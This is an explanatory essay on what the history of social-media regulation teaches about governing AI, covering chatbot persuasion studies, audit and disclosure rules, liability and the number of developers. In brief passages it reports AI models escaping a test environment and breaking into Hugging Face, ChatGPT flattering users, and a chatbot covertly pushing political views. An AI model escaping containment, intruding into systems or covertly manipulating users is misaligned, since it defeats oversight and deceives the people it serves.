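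It is harder for chatbots to change people's views of candidates than of policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment before the 2024 American election in which conversations with a chatbot moved support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris by 2 to 3 points out of 100. Similar chatbots in Canada and Poland moved the other side's supporters by up to 10 points (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

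Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A short conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed with the cause. Like Facebook's 2010 turnout message, such a chatbot could be most useful for mobilising one side.

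### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All these experiments paid people to have a political conversation. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when a company covertly promotes its opinions during ordinary use, as many people fear. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use their chatbot for everyday questions. For eight weeks in 2026, whenever a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) came up naturally, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on it. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

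The table compares the results with those of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested chatbots against campaign advertisements. The figures are percentage-point changes in the share of people who took the side the message supported.

| Message | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign video for lower college fees for illegal immigrants | 13.5 | Chen and colleagues |
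| Chatbot conversation on the same subject | 20.3 | Chen and colleagues |
| Campaign video against a higher minimum wage | 5.9 (estimated from an earlier study) | Chen and colleagues |
| Chatbot conversation on the same subject | 13.6 | Chen and colleagues |
| One open conversation about a basic income | 21 | Velez and colleagues |
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion about a basic income | 1 | Velez and colleagues |

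On a fuller measure of opinion, hidden persuasion shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation. One reason is that the chatbot mentioned a basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants never saw a mention, although the researchers had added economic news to the home page to create more openings. Even the participants who did see one shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a whole conversation.

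People also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that pushed harder would probably lose more users, and perhaps some of its influence too. In one experiment, ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's mistakes about economics when they perceived it as politically biased (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*).

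A small effect could still decide a close election. If half the voters used one company's chatbot and it moved 1% of them from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by one percentage point, more than Trump's lead in any of the three states that decided the 2016 election. But the study's one-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero, and the researchers chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move. The effect could also be larger, because they used mild instructions and did not train the model to persuade, and the participants knew they were in a study. A company determined to persuade its users might have more effect over several years.

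### An answer and a feed

In one respect, the owner of a chatbot has more control over what people read than the owner of a feed. A feed's owner chooses among posts that other people have written, while a chatbot's owner shapes the words themselves. The user also gets one answer where a feed would show several people disagreeing.

But a feed shows political content to people who didn't ask for it, while a chatbot mostly responds to questions. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Requests for advice on how to vote made up 0.01%. These figures may rise as people get used to asking.

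Outsiders can also check a chatbot more easily than a Facebook feed. When Zittrain warned about digital gerrymandering, nobody outside Facebook could compare what different voters saw. Anyone can ask Grok the same 41 questions every week and publish the answers. This works less well if the chatbot adapts to what it remembers about each user, because a tester with a new account may get different answers than a long-standing customer would.

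Competition limits an owner's power only over users who notice a change and care enough to leave. Grok's extreme posts in 2025 were easy to notice, and its users could have switched to ChatGPT within a minute. But most people would see no reason to switch over a slight bias in how an assistant describes a tax or a war.

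## What does the platform experience teach about governing AI?

Many critics of the platforms want governments to regulate AI companies sooner and more firmly than they regulated Facebook, because competition won't correct a bias that users don't notice. Platform history best supports their argument that outsiders need a legal right to inspect what the companies do. The case for acting early is weaker, because early rules are often wrong and hard to change. Platform history helps least with the question of how many companies should hold the most dangerous AI models, because social networks never gave individual users the means to make a weapon.

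### Acting early

In May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT came out, American senators from both parties agreed at a hearing that they must not repeat the mistakes they had made with social media (Carlton and Neikrie, *To Move Forward with AI, Look to the Fight for Social Media*, 2023). *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024), by the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier, makes this argument at length. It lists five harmful features that AI shares with social media: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. Sanders and Schneier thought the biggest mistake had been to leave social media unregulated, and that for AI "it's not too late".

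Part of their forecast has come true. They expected advertising to reach chatbots, and OpenAI began testing it two years later. They also expected companies to make it hard for users to move the information a personal assistant has about them to a rival, but so far users can ask the assistant to write it down.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why regulation is hard to time. While a technology is new, a government can change it easily, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Facebook is a good example of this problem, which is called the Collingridge dilemma. A law on ranked feeds would have been easy to apply in 2006, but the users who protested against News Feed that year were worried about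 privacy, and hardly anyone was talking about elections or ethnic violence.

Early rules can also be mistaken. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 with message boards in mind, and 30 years later it defeated the Rohingya refugees' lawsuit. AI changes faster than message boards did. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that in September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals a House task force on AI had published less than two years earlier. Johnson had a reason to say this, because his party's leader opposes new AI laws, but the risk of AI rules quickly becoming outdated is real.

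California's main AI safety law shows how a rule can go out of date. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability needs three times that much computing in 2025, and better methods halve the requirement every year. By 2027 a developer could build an equally dangerous model with 0.75 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the law wouldn't apply to it. The legislature foresaw this and wrote in the law that models behind the frontier might one day need another law. But it also removed a power that would have let the state's attorney general adjust which developers the law covers, according to California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the state assembly.

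Another objection is that early rules protect large companies, which can afford lawyers, and Europe's privacy law did have this effect for a while. California tried to avoid it by reserving the strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Three business groups objected that small developers can build risky models too, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Large technology companies belong to these groups and would like their smaller rivals to face the same costs, but the groups are right that exempting small developers from the strictest duties leaves a gap.

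Collingridge advised policymakers to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. That favours early rules that gather information, such as a duty to report accidents, over early rules about how to build a model. The reports would help lawmakers write a better rule if the danger is real, and the duty would do little harm if it is not.

### Access that companies can withdraw

Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's team on the ethics of machine learning in 2017, recalls that social media companies began giving outside researchers internal data around then, hoping to prevent harm. American law didn't require them to share it, so they could stop. Belli (2026) gives three examples of companies restricting access in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements. In 2023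 Twitter ended free access to its data interface for academics and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram.

Facebook said it suspended the New York researchers to protect users' privacy, and that its settlement with the FTC required this. The FTC replied publicly that the settlement did not. Privacy can be a good reason to limit access, as the Cambridge Analytica scandal showed, but here the company the researchers were investigating decided whether that reason applied.

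Belli thinks chatbots are harder to study than feeds. Anyone can collect public posts, but only the user and the company see a private conversation. Outsiders can test a chatbot with their own questions, but they can't find out what it tells a lonely 15-year-old after three months of conversation unless the company or the teenager shows them.

Europe, California and the White House have since taken different approaches to inspecting AI companies.

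| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | One way to meet duties under a binding law, the AI Act | Binding law | Voluntary |
| Outside checks | Required, with two exceptions | Company must disclose how far outsiders took part | Company hires an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Who receives the findings | The EU's AI Office | The public, in summary | A committee of the company's board |
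| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million | $1 million per violation | None |

The European *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is the most demanding. It requires companies to have independent evaluators test the most advanced general-purpose AI models. A company may skip this if its model is about as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The European think tank interface had proposed allowing only the second exception, and only after a four-week search. Once a model is on sale, the company must give some outside evaluators free access. If they follow the code's conditions, it may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. It normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Rules like these would have made it much harder for Facebook to shut out the New York researchers.

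Under the code, companies still make the first judgement about what access is appropriate for evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that evaluators often get little time, little information and limited access to the model. They complain that the code doesn't define "appropriate" access. The code does give examples, such as a version of the model with few safeguards, and suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

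The EU's AI Office, which enforces these duties, gained the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

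An incident that July showed why the office needs its own information. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post, according to an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Under the code, companies are to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

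SB 53 relies on disclosure. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. A large developer must now publish its method for managing catastrophic risks and a summary of its assessments. It must also say to what extent outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require it to use any. It may not make false or misleading statements about any of this, so the state can punish a company that breaks its published promises.

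Belli argues that the EU and California both depend mainly on companies' assessments of themselves. This is true of California's SB 53 but too harsh on the EU, where the code of practice requires outside evaluators and the AI Office can run its own tests.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 goes further on audits than California's law does, but less far on everything else. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the companies' minimum standards for safety controls are not due until a month after the auditors start.

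The standards matter more than the auditors. An accountant checks a company's books against rules the company did not write. But if an AI company's own rule is to test once a year whether a model can help with biological weapons, an auditor can truthfully report that the company follows it, even if the model changes every month. Belli prefers Europe's approach to food regulation, in which the law defines what is safe and public authorities take samples.

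### Promises and insiders

Platforms' voluntary measures sometimes worked. WhatsApp limited forwarding without a law requiring it, and said that forwarding fell. But voluntary measures can end when they become costly or unpopular, as Meta's American fact-checking did in 2025. Arun compares self-regulation to foxes guarding a henhouse. Platforms still regulate most material made with AI themselves. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, studied 40 popular platforms and found that just over two-thirds had published policies specifically on such material, while the rest relied on their general rules.

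AI companies have an additional reason to break promises because they are racing one another. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it told the legislature that without a law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Anthropic already did most of what the bill required, so the law would require little change from it and might require more from its rivals. But the reasoning is right, and it applies to Anthropic's own promises too.

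President Trump called the September accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. A voluntary agreement could be useful in this way, because lawmakers can see which steps work before requiring them. A discussion draft in Congress, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026), already has a section on independent verification.

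Governments can also abandon voluntary schemes. In June 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to set up voluntary security checks of advanced models for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). He had abolished an earlier federal safety review 17 months before, and a draft of the new order had proposed 90 days for the checks, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). In September a coalition of advocates asked him to publish the rules for the new checks, objecting in a letter released by ARI (2026) to a confidential process that gave the government early access to models.

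If promises are unreliable and outsiders can't see inside, the public depends on employees to disclose what is happening. Frances Haugen's disclosures about Instagram show how much one employee can reveal, but a leak is limited to what that person could copy. Employees who stay and complain may achieve nothing. According to a New York Times report that Duball summarises, OpenAI managers ignored staff who had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in.

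SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain colleagues. It doesn't cover reports to journalists, who also received documents from Haugen. The legislature removed contractors from this part of the bill. At the platforms, contractors reviewed most of the worst posts, so a similar law for social media would have left out many of the people who knew most about those posts. The EU's AI Office has opened a confidential reporting channel for people who work with AI companies.

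### Liability for design

Liability is a partial answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because a law that lets victims sue after they are harmed doesn't require anyone to predict what a new technology will do. But liability took a long time to reach the platforms, partly because of Section 230. The Los Angeles verdict and the states' settlement with Meta came in 2026, more than a decade after teenagers joined Instagram in large numbers.

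Lawsuits over chatbots have come sooner. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She argued that the product's design drew him into an intense emotional relationship and that the company did too little to protect him. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as speech protected by the First Amendment. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was to blame. The parents of a 16-year-old who died in April 2025 brought a similar case against OpenAI.

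Section 230 is a weaker defence for chatbot companies than it was for Facebook, because a chatbot composes its own sentences. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it doesn't cover such systems, but the courts haven't settled the question. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false information its chatbot gave a customer about a refund, and made the airline pay. Sanders and Schneier (2025) note in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* that insurers have since begun to cover this kind of mistake. An insurer that charges careless companies more would give them a reason to improve before anyone sues.

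California has combined liability with specific rules. Since January 2026, companies that offer companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not a person and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

Nobody knows how common the harm is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure doesn't show whether the chatbot made them safer or less safe, and outsiders could not have produced or checked it.

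Liability works less well for disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would prevent a one-in-a-thousand chance of $200 billion in damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. But a company worth $20 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $20 million, and it saves money by skipping the safeguard. Lawsuits can therefore encourage companies to protect individual teenagers, but a government that wants to prevent a catastrophe has to inspect models beforehand.

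### Few developers or many?

Most critics of the platforms want to spread control more widely. In *How to Think About Making AI and Social Media Pro-Human*, Reisman (2026) treats AI and social media as one problem because AI increasingly selects and writes what people read. He wants individuals and communities to choose and govern the services that filter information for them. Sanders and Schneier recommend open-source models and public ones, such as Switzerland's Apertus. Elon Musk could still change Grok's politics, but fewer people would depend on Grok if they had many assistants to choose from.

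Spreading control of social networks had modest downsides, but spreading control of AI could also give more people dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Sanders and Schneier themselves warned in 2024 that tools for inventing thousands of fake people would be "easily available to us all".

People who favour a few closely supervised developers argue that inspectors can get to know six companies but not six hundred. Having more developers also means more chances for one to be careless. Suppose each has a 2% chance a year of releasing a catastrophically dangerous model or letting thieves steal one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one such failure in a given year is about 11% with six developers and 70% with sixty.

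A company can also correct a model that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did within days when ChatGPT began flattering users. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can train it to ignore its safeguards.

The EU's code shows how open models can weaken controls on closed ones. It exempts a company from protecting a model against theft if anyone can download a more capable one. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little, but each powerful open release reduces the number of models that companies have to protect.

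The case for having many AI developers rests partly on doubts about how well governments would supervise a few. A few rich companies can influence their regulators, as Arun argues the platforms have done. The amendments to SB 53 and the cut from 90 days to 30 suggest that AI companies can do this too. Governments may also misuse a small number of companies, as critics say the American government did when it had Apple remove ICEBlock. When everyone relies on a few models, one company's neglect affects millions of people. Burmese speakers had to wait for Facebook to hire reviewers, but with an open-weight model they could adapt it to their language themselves. Independent researchers can study such a model without asking permission, and small organisations can use it to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

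Platform history supports some of these worries about concentration. It shows what happened when a few companies had little supervision, from Myanmar to Cambridge Analytica. No government supervised the platforms closely until Europe's recent laws, so nuclear power and aviation provide better evidence of how a few companies behave under close supervision.

The platform experience also doesn't show that having many AI developers would be safe. Most harm on social networks needed an audience or a group. A false story that reaches ten people usually does little damage, so a small network with bad rules usually did little harm. But a person who uses an AI model to help release a virus needs no audience. SB 53 addresses single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A small developer's model could contribute to such an incident as easily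 as a large developer's, if it were capable enough.

The two aims conflict less than they seem to. Sanders and Schneier want regulators to make companies let users take their personal data to another assistant, which would weaken the companies' hold on their customers without giving anyone a dangerous model. Banning payments for default placement and letting communities choose their own filters would have the same effect. The main conflict is over whether developers should publish the most capable models. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, and some of their makers, including DeepSeek, are in China, where American and European regulators have little influence. Keeping the newest abilities with a few companies may therefore delay their spread by only a few months. That delay would help most if governments and software makers used it to fix the weaknesses those abilities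 would expose.
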